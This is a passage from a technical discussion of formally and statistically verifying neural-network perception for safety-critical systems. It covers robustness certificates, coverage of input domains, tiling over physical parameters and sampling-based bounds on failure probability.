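The 500-neuron network recognises human activities from wearable sensors. At a threshold of 0.9 and a radius of 0.01, the 2026 tool proved in about 11 seconds that confident answers do not conflict. Checking the stricter 2024 property timed out after two hours. The inputs run from −1 to 1, so this radius corresponds to a little over one brightness level in an image. At a threshold of 0.6, the tool found a counterexample.

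The figure of 9,518 neurons is less impressive than it looks because, for images, Fukuda and colleagues' proofs cover all pairs of inputs only within a small box around one picture. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the box extends at most 12 of 256 levels in each direction. Even with this restriction, their method and the one it builds on together solved only 42 of 117 traffic-sign problems, with time limits of up to two hours.

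Lipschitz networks are the only ones in the table that have reached the size of modern image classifiers, because their certificates need no search. *LipNeXt* reports improving on earlier work on ImageNet by 8% at a radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) also avoids the size limit, by giving a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

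### Abstention as part of the claim

A global proof covers every image the car's camera can record, so an assessor doesn't have to check whether the next image lies in a verified region. For each image, the network either abstains or gives an answer that no change within ε can turn into a different answer. But a network that always abstains also satisfies this definition, and a stable answer can be wrong, so the assessor still needs to know how often the network abstains and how often its answers are wrong.

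Suppose the red-light engineers rebuild their network so that it abstains whenever it cannot certify its answer at 2/255. In the earlier example, 8,000 correct answers had certificates, and so did perhaps 25 of the 100 wrong ones. If the rebuilt network behaves the same way, the 10,000 labelled images divide as follows:

| Outcome | Images | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8,000 | – |
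| Wrong answer | 25 | 0.35% |
| Abstention | 1,975 | 20.4% |

Both bounds come from counting and require images drawn from the input distribution. Each holds at 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Stating only the first bound would be misleading, because the network reduced its error rate from 1% to 0.25% by withholding 75 wrong answers along with 1,900 correct ones.

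The proof affects neither figure, but it does protect against small changes. The rebuilt network is globally robust at 4/255 by the midpoint argument. For the 8,000 correctly answered images, a change of up to four levels per pixel can cause an abstention but never the opposite answer. The 1,975 abstentions lack this protection, so a small change could turn one into a wrong answer. If an attacker can make changes of this size without altering the true label, the proof guarantees only that wrong answers are confined to the 2,000 images that the network did not answer correctly. The abstention rate therefore largely determines the worst-case error rate too.

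The vehicle must also respond when the network abstains. Athavale and colleagues (2026) suggest that low confidence could trigger manual intervention, but a car approaching a junction may not have time for that. If it treats every abstention as a red light, it will sometimes brake without reason. If it relies on a map or a second sensor instead, the claim depends on how well they work when the camera network abstains, and haze or low sun could affect several sensors at once.

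The global proof holds on any road, but the two rates hold only for the conditions in which the engineers collected their images. Counting abstentions requires no labeled images, so a manufacturer can track the abstention rate across a whole fleet. A rise from 20% to 35% would show that conditions have changed. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the answers are still right, because networks can also be stable on unfamiliar images.

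## How much of the domain the verified regions cover

Among networks of practical size, only Lipschitz networks have global proofs. For other networks, engineers have local certificates, each for a single ball. What engineers can infer about the next image depends on how much of the domain these balls cover, which can be measured in two ways.

Coverage by volume is the share of the input space that lies inside verified regions. It gives every possible image the same weight, including pictures of random noise. Coverage by probability is the probability that an input met in operation lies inside a verified region. If U is the set of all images in verified regions and D is the input distribution, this probability is

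C = ∫ over U of D(x) dx.

C is the probability that an image from the driving domain falls inside a verified region, so the uncovered mass is 1 − C. C can be much higher or lower than the fraction of the input space's volume that the regions fill, because street scenes are a tiny part of the space of all images. For example, regions that fill 99% of the space could miss every image the camera records.

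### Tiling an image space

A norm ball of radius 2/255 is a cube that spans 4/255 of the range of each pixel value, so it takes 255/4 = 63.75 spans to fill the range. Covering all possible images with one pixel value would take 64 balls, and covering those with two values would take 64 × 64 = 4,096. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. The space of such pictures has 63.75^3,072 times the volume of one ball, so covering it takes at least that many balls, or about 10^5,543.

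The 8,000 certificates in the red-light example therefore cover at most about one part in 10 to the power 5,539 of the space. A larger radius doesn't help much, since covering the space at 8/255 still takes about 10 to the power 3,694 balls. Neither does counting only images that can be stored with 256 brightness levels. Each ball at the original radius then holds five levels per value, and covering the space still takes at least 10 to the power 5,251 balls.

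Small cells can cover the whole domain when each input consists of very few numbers. Zhao and colleagues worked on a public challenge from Siemens Mobility in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. They divided the whole square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. Estimating the network's failure rate by sampling took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole square. Adding a third coordinate with the same range and cell width would raise the number of cells to 15.6 million, and a fourth would raise it to 3.9 billion, which would take about five years at the same speed.

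### Measuring coverage by probability

Nobody has a formula for D, so engineers have to estimate C from data. After fixing the verified regions, they draw m fresh images from the input distribution and count how many lie within the radius of a certified centre. This only requires comparing images, with no labels or further proofs. Each fresh image falls inside the regions with probability C, so the count follows a binomial distribution.

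Suppose the red-light engineers draw 10,000 fresh images and find 9,000 of them inside the verified regions. Then C is at least 89.5% at 95% confidence. If they find none inside, they can only bound C from above. The probability that all m images miss the regions is (1 − C)^m, which drops below 5% once C exceeds about 3/m. With m = 10,000, C is at most about 0.03% at the same confidence.

These bounds require images that played no part in choosing the regions. If the engineers add certificates around test images that fell outside the regions, they need another sample to measure the new coverage. The images must also be independent. Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so certifying some frames of a drive and testing on others would inflate the count of covered images.

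A leave-one-out count estimates the uncovered mass without the cost of a second sample. For each of the n images they already have, the engineers check whether it lies in the ball around any of the others. The estimate, G, is the share of images that lie in no other image's ball.

The leave-one-out count is a version of the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while working on the Enigma cipher, according to *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011). Given a sample of animals, it estimates the "missing mass", the total probability of all the species not yet seen. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of sightings. After six zebras, three elephants and one lion, it is 1/10. If we set aside one sighting and treat it as the next one, its species is new only if it appears nowhere else in the record. The leave-one-out count applies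 the same idea to balls, with "in no other ball" in place of "seen only once".

Balls are harder to analyse than species because they overlap. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, proves that G differs from the uncovered mass by at most

1/n + √(3/(nδ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, that is 7.8 percentage points. A count on 10,000 fresh images would be accurate to about one point. For species, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case risk of the Good-Turing estimate, its mean squared error, at about 0.61/n, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 points at this sample size. Maurer assumes a ball around every image, while the engineers have balls only around certified ones. The proof appears to carry over, since it uses only the fact that each region depends on its own image, and an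 uncertified image can simply contribute an empty region.

Maurer also gives a one-sided estimate with a tighter guarantee. The engineers go through the images in order and compute the share that lie outside the balls around all earlier images. With 10,000 images, the probability that the uncovered mass exceeds this share by more than 2.5 percentage points is at most 5%. The share tends to overestimate the uncovered mass, because few or no earlier balls could contain the first images.

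Coverage measured for one set of certificates may not hold for another set of the same size. In Maurer's example, nearly all points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions, and a few lie at its centre. Almost all pairs of surface points are about 1.41 apart. If each certificate covers a ball with a radius between 1 and 1.41, a ball around a surface point contains almost none of the other surface points, but a ball around the centre contains every point. Coverage is therefore 100% if the centre is one of the certified points and close to zero if it is not. Engineers who retrain the network or collect new images have to measure coverage again.

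### Why fresh images miss the balls

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) compared every MNIST test image with its closest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart and most pairs were much further apart, while the radii in the paper's MNIST verification experiments were at most 0.1. At these radii, no test image lies in the pixel ball around another, so the leave-one-out estimate of the uncovered mass is 100%. If one certified half of the 10,000 images and used the other half as the fresh sample, none of the fresh images would fall inside a ball, and coverage would be at most 0.06% at 95% confidence.

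For other datasets, published measurements mostly cover images with different labels. The values below come from Yang and colleagues and from *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.812 | 207 |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.345 | 88 |
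| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.220 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.114 | 29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 28 |

A new image could be closer than this to a training image of its own class, so the table alone does not show how many new images fall inside the balls. But Park and colleagues also tested a classifier that gives each test image the label of its nearest training image, and it had a high error rate. Whenever it is wrong, the nearest training image belongs to another class. For CIFAR-10, that means no training image lies within 0.220, which is 28 times the radius of 2/255. The misclassified test images are therefore far outside every verified region.

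Traffic signs are closer together. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives distances from 0.07 to 0.62 between German traffic signs of different classes. The smallest is still about 18 brightness levels, or nine times the radius.

The distances are large because a single pixel that differs too much puts an image outside a ball. Suppose a fixed camera photographs the same red light twice, and noise shifts every value by a random amount with a standard deviation of one brightness level. About nine in ten values would then differ by two levels or less between the pictures, but all 3,072 would almost never do so, so a certificate for the first picture would almost never cover the second.

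### The cost of verifying more balls

Engineers can enlarge the covered set by verifying more balls, and recent work has made this faster. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen presented BaVerLy, a verifier that handles many balls together, at the OOPSLA conference in 2025. It analyses each ball separately up to a middle layer of the network, where the representations of same-class images tend to be more alike than their pixels. It then groups balls that activate similar sets of neurons and tries to prove each group stable at once. If a proof fails, the solver identifies one ball that may be unstable. BaVerLy analyses this ball alone and continues with the rest, reusing earlier results. It also learns during the run which group size is fastest.

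On sets of 100 images of one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the balls one by one, and 4.1 times as fast at best. The average time per set fell from 13 hours to 5. At that rate, the 8,000 certificates in the red-light example would take about 400 hours instead of 1,040, although the networks in the experiments had at most 7,144 neurons. Larger sets reduce the time per ball further because they contain more images that the network processes similarly. It fell by a factor of up to four as the set grew from 10 images to 1,000, though this was at a tiny radius of 0.00001.

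These savings matter to anyone comparing two networks on a test set, which is the use Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen intend. They note that the results give no guarantee for balls outside the set. A speed-up of 4.1 times also reduces the number of balls needed to cover an image space by less than a factor of ten. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a radius of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, so each ball contains no stored image except its own centre.

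### Coverage in learned features

When the pixel space has too many dimensions, engineers can compress each image into a few numbers and measure coverage in the compressed space. Zhao and colleagues did this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. They used 8 numbers per image for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divided the compressed space into cells, and estimated the probability of each cell.

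Even this space was too large to cover. If each of the 16 numbers used for CIFAR-10 ranged over an interval of length 1, there would already be about 280 trillion cells of the chosen width, 0.125. They evaluated only the 23,000 most probable cells, which took 43 hours at 6.74 seconds each. For MNIST they evaluated 170,000. They suggest continuing in order of decreasing probability until the evaluated cells hold, for example, 99% of the probability. A risk bound could then count the remaining 1% as failures.

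However, Zhao and colleagues estimated the failure rate of each cell in the compressed space from norm balls around many sampled images. Almost all the images in a cell lie outside those balls, so the cell is not a verified region. They acknowledge that compression makes the input distribution easier to learn but does not reduce the number of pixel cells to check, because robustness is a property of the pixels.

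Another approach verifies regions of a network's intermediate values. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe earlier work on "shared certificates", in which a verifier proves that every set of intermediate values in a region, called a template, leads to the same answer. When a new ball's intermediate values all fall inside a template, the proof for that ball is complete. One template can cover balls around images whose pixels differ greatly. Producing the templates takes several hours, and the largest speed-up was 1.21 times.

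Coverage in a hidden layer also depends on which differences between images the network discards. If it maps a faint red lamp and a dark one to nearly the same intermediate values, a template can cover both, and the network gives the wrong answer for one of them. A high share of new images inside templates would show that the network processes them like earlier images, which is weaker than showing that the images themselves are alike.

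### Counting combinations of ODD parameters

Regulators describe the domain by its ODD. In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable across its whole ODD. The test data must also cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness. For the related objective of robustness in adverse conditions, EASA describes formal methods as promising but notes that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

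The guidance leaves open how an applicant shows completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for this. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), divide the work into five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
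2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physical laws or only from statistics.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical for safety.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, called bins, with finer bins where the parameter matters more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test scenario, and list the empty ones.

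Coverage is the number of combinations that have a scenario divided by the number that remain after the third step. The procedure requires 100% coverage, so engineers turn the combinations without a scenario into new scenarios, run them and recalculate coverage.

The test case was VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds until their closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values).

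| Stage | Combinations | Combinations with data |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | – |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed and previous advice fixed | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Non-critical encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction uses the physics of the encounter. An aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, and a near miss means coming within 100 feet vertically. With 10 seconds left, two aircraft more than about 630 feet apart vertically cannot come that close if one of them flies level. The researchers remove such combinations, along with those in which the aircraft are already moving apart. The data came from 1.97 million states recorded in earlier simulations that were not designed for coverage, so the low percentages are unsurprising. Most of the combinations with data were among those removed in this step.

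Stefani and colleagues call the reduction from 192,000 to 76,416 conservative, arguing that it discards nothing relevant to safety. Their argument is convincing for the altitude limit but less so for aircraft that are moving apart, since wrong advice could turn them towards each other. The earlier, much larger reduction, by a factor of 288, rests on a choice of scenarios, and the remaining combinations include none in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

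The percentage also measures coverage by volume, because every combination counts equally. The 2,001 combinations might include most of the encounters that occur in service, or few of them. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can direct effort towards improbable conditions, and they allow engineers to filter out improbable combinations if the authority accepts it. With records of real operation, one could also apply the Good-Turing estimate, treating the combinations of bins as species because they do not overlap. The share of independent encounters that fall in a combination seen only once would estimate the probability that a new encounter falls in an unseen combination.

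One of the other coverage measures they review, the union of spheres around the samples, resembles a collection of norm balls. This measure is very sensitive to the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. They also mention work on road vehicles that divides an ODD into small "micro-ODDs" and builds a completeness argument from them.

### Whose description of the domain

A combination counts as covered once one scenario falls in it, whether or not the network behaved correctly, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, raise a deeper objection. People describe a domain by road layouts, markings, weather and other road users, but a network receives arrays of numbers. Conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog and rain, need not be the ones that are difficult for the network.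 In one of their examples, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus, and no list of weather and road types would reveal that error. They conclude that testing organised mainly around the human description leads to false confidence, and that refining the description or adding data will "at best" plug a few more holes.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description of the domain to design the network, then probing the trained network to find out where it works. Engineers would add monitoring and other safeguards to cover the gaps. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, because someone would have to translate the network's internal domain into terms a safety engineer can use, and each retraining could change that domain.

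The objection is much stronger for some systems than for others. The inputs to VerticalCAS are the same five variables that define its ODD, so a region of the ODD is also a region of the network's input space. A camera-based network takes images instead, and a combination of conditions such as "clear day, dry road, 50 metres from the signal" includes images of every junction against every background. A correct answer on one of those images is little evidence about the rest. It is still useful to find combinations with no tested images, because they show which conditions nobody has tested. But testing some images in a combination supports a claim about all of them only in special cases, for example where a known camera model turns a few physical parameters into an image and a proof can cover every value of those parameters.

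## Complete coverage over a few physical parameters

Engineers can prove a property for every input in a stated domain if a few physical quantities determine the image. When a camera views an unchanging road, for example, its images depend only on its position and direction, for instance its distance from the centreline and its viewing angle. Engineers can divide the range of these two numbers into tiles and check every tile, whereas covering all possible small colour images would take more than 10^5,000 norm balls.

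### Tiling the states of the world

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Tiler. It needs three descriptions. The state space S is the set of all situations in which the network has to work. The observation process g gives, for each state, the set of inputs that the sensor could record. A function λ gives the true answer for each state. Tiler then takes five steps:

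1. Divide S into tiles that together cover all of it.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest true answer, l and u.
3. For each tile, compute a box in the input space that contains every input the sensor could record from a state in that tile.
4. Use a verifier to find bounds l' and u' on the network's output for all inputs in the box.
5. Bound the network's error in the tile by e = max(u' − l, u − l').

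The largest e over all tiles bounds the error for every input that the sensor could record in the domain.

In the main case study, a network estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels. The scene is a straight road with a centreline and two side lines. The offset runs from −40 to 40 units and the angle from −60 to 60 degrees. Yang and Rinard suggest reading a unit as about 5 centimetres, so the camera can be up to 2 metres off centre. Dividing these ranges into tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles.

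The third step uses the geometry of the camera to find the range of brightness each pixel can take. Each pixel in the lower half of the image shows one point on the road. As the camera moves within a tile, that point moves across a small patch of road, and the darkest and brightest spots in the patch set the pixel's range. The brightness of this road varies only across its width, so checking a few extreme camera positions is enough to find the range. Together, these ranges form a box that resembles a norm ball, except that each pixel has its own range.

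Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the verifier shows that the network's output stays between 9.7 and 10.6. The error is then at most max(10.6 − 10.0, 10.1 − 9.7) = 0.6. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1 here, because the method compares opposite ends of the two ranges.

The full run solved 3.84 million optimisation problems in about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the estimate is never wrong by more than 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) or 7.13 degrees. On 99% of the state space, the offset error is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. Sampled images gave errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so most of the worst-case bound reflects real errors of the network. The proof covers the whole domain, but in a small part of it the network can be wrong by about half a metre, which is serious in a lane 2.5 metres wide.

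Smaller tiles give tighter bounds but create more verification problems. Larger tiles don't always reduce the total computation, because the verifier has to consider more combinations of neuron states in each one. Yang and Rinard therefore also tried starting with large tiles and splitting only those that failed. With the tolerance set at 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees, this verified 99.7% of the state space in about 9 hours, while uniformly small tiles needed 45.5 hours for the same share. The percentage is measured by volume over the parameter range.

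In another case study, a network classifies a road sign as a square, triangle or circle from 32 by 32 laser distance measurements. The state is the sensor's distance, its angle and the shape of the sign. The verifier proved the answer correct on 96.9% of the state space in 4.8 hours with 5,400 tiles per shape, and on 98.6% in 9.9 hours with 21,600 tiles per shape. Splitting only the failed tiles also reached 98.6%, in 2.1 hours. The laser noise follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so no finite box holds every possible reading. Yang and Rinard extended each range by five standard deviations, so that the box contains all 1,024 readings with a probability above 99.9%. The guarantee still covers every state in the verified tiles, but it allows a small probability of failure for each state.

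### Why these proofs establish correctness

Unlike a local robustness certificate, Tiler starts from the state of the world. That state determines the true answer, so nobody has to label an image. In a red-light version, the lamp's state would be one of the parameters, as the sign's shape is in the laser example, so every tile would have a single true label.

This also handles images with no clear label. If haze makes a red lamp and a dark lamp look identical, the same image lies in the box of a "red light" tile and the box of a "no red light" tile. The network's answer for that image cannot be right for both states, so the proof fails in at least one tile, even though a norm-ball certificate could hold around the same image.

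A failed tile does not always mean that the network makes a mistake there, because the box also contains inputs that no state in the tile produces. Yang and Rinard found that some of the laser inputs that caused failures looked nothing like the true shape, while others did resemble it, which suggests a real weakness. Smaller tiles shrink the boxes and remove failures caused by the unrealistic inputs.

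The boxes can also show whether a new input belongs to the domain. Yang and Rinard tested this with 500 images from the road scene, 500 noisy versions and 500 images of a wider road with a double centreline. The check accepted all of the first group, as its construction guarantees, and rejected all of the others. Searching every box took about a second per image, and restricting the search to states near the network's estimate cut this to 0.04 seconds.

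### Haze, contrast and blur

Weather adds parameters that the drawn road lacks. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe haze, contrast and blur each by a single strength ε between 0 and 1. Haze mixes every pixel value x with a haze colour C:

x' = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C.

Haze leaves the image unchanged at ε = 0 and turns it into a uniform patch of colour at ε = 1. For a given image, the haze formula is linear in ε, so a verifier can treat ε as the only free quantity and check every strength up to a limit at once. The contrast formula pushes brightness away from mid-grey and cuts it off at black and white, and blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The researchers proved results only for haze and examined contrast and blur by testing.

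They ran the verifier on 30 images of German 70 km/h signs, using two small networks that classified 81.6% and 84.7% of speed signs correctly. For one sign, a change of about 0.002 per pixel, half a brightness level, was enough to make either network misclassify it, yet one network withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. White haze of strength 0.451 shifts a black pixel by 115 brightness levels, so the per-pixel change a network tolerates does not reliably predict how much haze it tolerates.

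For all 30 signs, testing had already found the same limits as the proof, but a CIFAR-10 image shows why the proof is still necessary. The test procedure searches for the limit by repeated halving. It tried a haze strength of 0.5, where the network was wrong, then 0.25, where it was right, and eventually settled on 0.365. The verifier found an error at 0.0723, and the network stayed wrong up to at least 0.15, a range the halving never tested. The network was right again at 0.18 and wrong once more at 0.365.

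For each photograph, these proofs cover one line of images, running from the clear picture towards plain haze. A photograph of another sign lies on a different line. The true label also becomes unclear as the haze thickens. In tests of the two most accurate networks, haze seemed to have almost no effect on how 50 km/h signs were classified, but only because both networks classify plain haze as a 50 km/h sign.

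### Trained generators in place of the camera

Real scenes are too complicated for a formula that traces every pixel, so some researchers train a network to produce the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading error, plus two "latent" numbers that account for other variation, such as where the centreline dashes appear.

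Katz and colleagues then joined the generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, and a verifier can bound its steering command for every state in a cell. The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could reach next under that range of commands, and repeating this gives every state it could reach later. With 16,384 cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft is near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof holds even if the network makes errors on individual images, as long as the aircraft stays on course.

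For driving, the most studied case is emergency braking before a stationary obstacle, with distance and speed as the state. A verifier has to follow the car through many steps, and its bounds loosen at each one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced this loosening by analysing several steps of the loop as one large network. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also works backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it, then shows that the car cannot be in any of them. This backward analysis completed 3,774 of the proofs in the grey-image benchmark.

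| Images and verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Each row covers the same 10,000 cells, and the grey benchmark has a verdict for every one. A cell with a failure contains at least one starting state from which the simulated car fails, though other states in the cell may be safe. In the colour benchmark, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimating network with one that is easier to verify. The replacement has an average error of 0.384 metres, compared with 0.166 metres for the original,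 so the colour result does not apply to the more accurate original network.

For the colour benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues trained an image generator in which each latent number is a physical quantity such as lighting, so a proof over a range of these numbers covers the corresponding conditions. A proof over a range of a GAN's latent numbers does not correspond to any known range of conditions, because those numbers have no physical meaning.

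Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent numbers, so each state produces exactly one image. On four control tasks, bounds for a GAN were 1.9 to 69 times wider than bounds for their model, but a single image per state cannot represent a change in the weather. They also train the generator so that the controller responds to its images as it does to the camera's. If this goal gets too much weight, the images become inaccurate while the car's simulated path stays nearly right. The generator then fits one particular controller, and engineers who retrain that controller would have to check the generator again.

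### The cost of each further parameter

As with pixel values, each further parameter multiplies the number of tiles. Adding haze in 100 steps to the 960,000 road tiles gives 96 million, which would take about two months on the same 40 processors instead of 15 hours. A red-light domain might need distance, sideways offset, haze, sun angle and lamp brightness. At 100 steps each, these five parameters give 100^5 = 10 billion tiles. At the 2.25 processor-seconds per tile of Yang and Rinard's run, this would take about 18 years on 40 processors. More hardware can make five parameters feasible, but each further parameter with 100 steps multiplies the computing time by 100, so a sixth would raise it to about 1,800 years on the same processors.

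Splitting tiles selectively can leave less of the domain undecided. Balancing a pole on a moving cart involves four state variables, so halving a tile along every variable creates 16 new tiles. Geng and colleagues instead split along one variable at a time, usually the one whose two halves lead to the most different control commands. With the same amount of computation, this reduced the undecided share of the starting states from 21.88% to 8.18%. The saving depends on large parts of the domain being easy to verify, which engineers discover only by running the proof.

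The braking benchmark has just two parameters, yet verifying its grey version took more than six GPU-minutes per cell. In the colour version, ten GPU-hours were enough to prove 120 cells for the simpler network but only 10 for the original, which estimates distance more accurately.

### The gap between the renderer and the road

All these proofs cover only the images that a formula or generator produces. Yang and Rinard's road has no other vehicles, shadows or worn paint, and the braking images come from a driving simulator or from generators trained on simulated images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states more generally that no established method exists for mathematically describing the range of real images a system might encounter. A poor generator can make the proof easier because it leaves out difficult images. Katz and colleagues rejected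 one of their generators because it produced only views between the centreline dashes.

One response is to use more realistic renderers. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the mapping from states to images out of geometric transformations that a verifier can bound. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images a camera could take as it moves continuously through a scene made of up to 750,000 coloured blobs, a format that can reproduce a real place in detail. Such a proof could cover every approach to one mapped junction, but a different junction would need its own scene and proof.

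Engineers can also account for the gap by adding a margin to the proof. If every real image differs from a rendered image of the same state by at most r per pixel, they can widen every box by r and run the verifier again. The result then holds for the real camera. Without a margin, the check for unfamiliar inputs would reject every daytime photograph, because the sky in the rendered images is exactly black and the boxes allow no other value there.

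The margin would have to be large. The colour generator of Akinwande and colleagues has a root-mean-square error of 0.118 even on simulator images held out from training. That is at least 15 brightness levels, whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and individual pixels can be much further off. Certificates for CIFAR-10 images were scarce at 8 levels. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

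*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) proves a bound on the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, for a wheeled robot and a pendulum. The bound holds for the entire state space, including states without data. The simulator resembles reality closely, but the paper does not prove a bound on the remaining gap between simulator and reality.

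Engineers can instead estimate the gap by driving the car, recording real images, and measuring the car's actual state with separate instruments. They would then count how many images fall inside the widened box for the state measured with each image. From this count they could compute a probabilistic bound on the coverage, as they would for norm balls.

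## Estimating the failure probability inside one region

The engineers still have to estimate the failure probability in each region around the 1,900 correctly classified red-light images without a certificate. They can't get it from the verifier, which returns the same verdict whether one image in the region changes the network's answer or half of them do.

### Probabilistic robustness

The definition needs a region around an image x and a distribution that assigns a probability to each altered image in it. The probabilistic robustness of the network in that region is

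P(f(x') = f(x)), where x' is a random image from the region.

The region's failure probability, q, is one minus this number. A change of answer is an error if the network's answer at the centre is right and the whole region has the same true label.

In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) use a looser version of this definition for norm balls. They count a changed answer as a failure only if the network's confidence in the new answer reaches a threshold. By default, they treat every image in the ball as equally likely. They compare networks with jet engines, whose manufacturers measure the average time between failures and use it in the safety analysis of the whole system. A network's failure probability can be used in the same way, unlike a yes-or-no verdict.

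A certificate implies q = 0 for every distribution on the region, but a tiny q does not imply a certificate, because the region can still contain many counterexamples. For example, the ball of radius 2/255 around a small colour image contains about 10^2,147 distinct 8-bit images. If one in a million of them changes the network's answer, about 10^2,141 are counterexamples.

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) also defines two measures of how close the network comes to failing. The deterministic robustness level is the lowest margin anywhere in the region. The probabilistic level is the highest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is never below the deterministic level. The two are equal at ε = 0.

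### Counting changed answers in a random sample

The simplest method is to draw n altered images at random, run the network on each, and count the number k whose answer differs from the centre's. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the value of q that solves

Σ (i = 0 to k) (n choose i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n − i) = 0.05.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer changes. If the true q were larger than the solution, a count this low would occur less than 5% of the time, so the solution is an upper bound at 95% confidence. With no changes, the equation becomes (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n. Under this zero-failure rule, the engineers need about 3/p random images with no changed answers to show that q is below a target p.

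Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

q ≤ k/n + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, not only for counts. However, its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reaching a small target takes far more images.

| Target p | Exact bound, no change | Exact bound, one change | Hoeffding, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.5 million |
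| 10^−4 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 150 million |
| 10^−6 | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | about 1.5 trillion |

If a computer runs the network on 10,000 images per second, three million images take five minutes and 1.5 trillion take almost five years. The engineers must also fix n in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer applies if they keep drawing new samples until one contains no changes.

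The binomial bound applies to any network that can be run. The number of random images it needs doesn't depend on image size, so 2,995 are enough for a target of 10^−3 whether each image has three thousand values or a million. Raising the confidence adds little computation. For all 1,900 red-light bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, each needs about 10.5/p images instead of 3/p. At p = 10^−3, that is 20 million runs in total, which take about half an hour at the same speed.

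Testing takes a long time when the target failure probability is small. At p = 10^−9, each region requires three billion images, which takes about three and a half days, so 1,900 regions take 18 years.

### Splitting a rare event into likely steps

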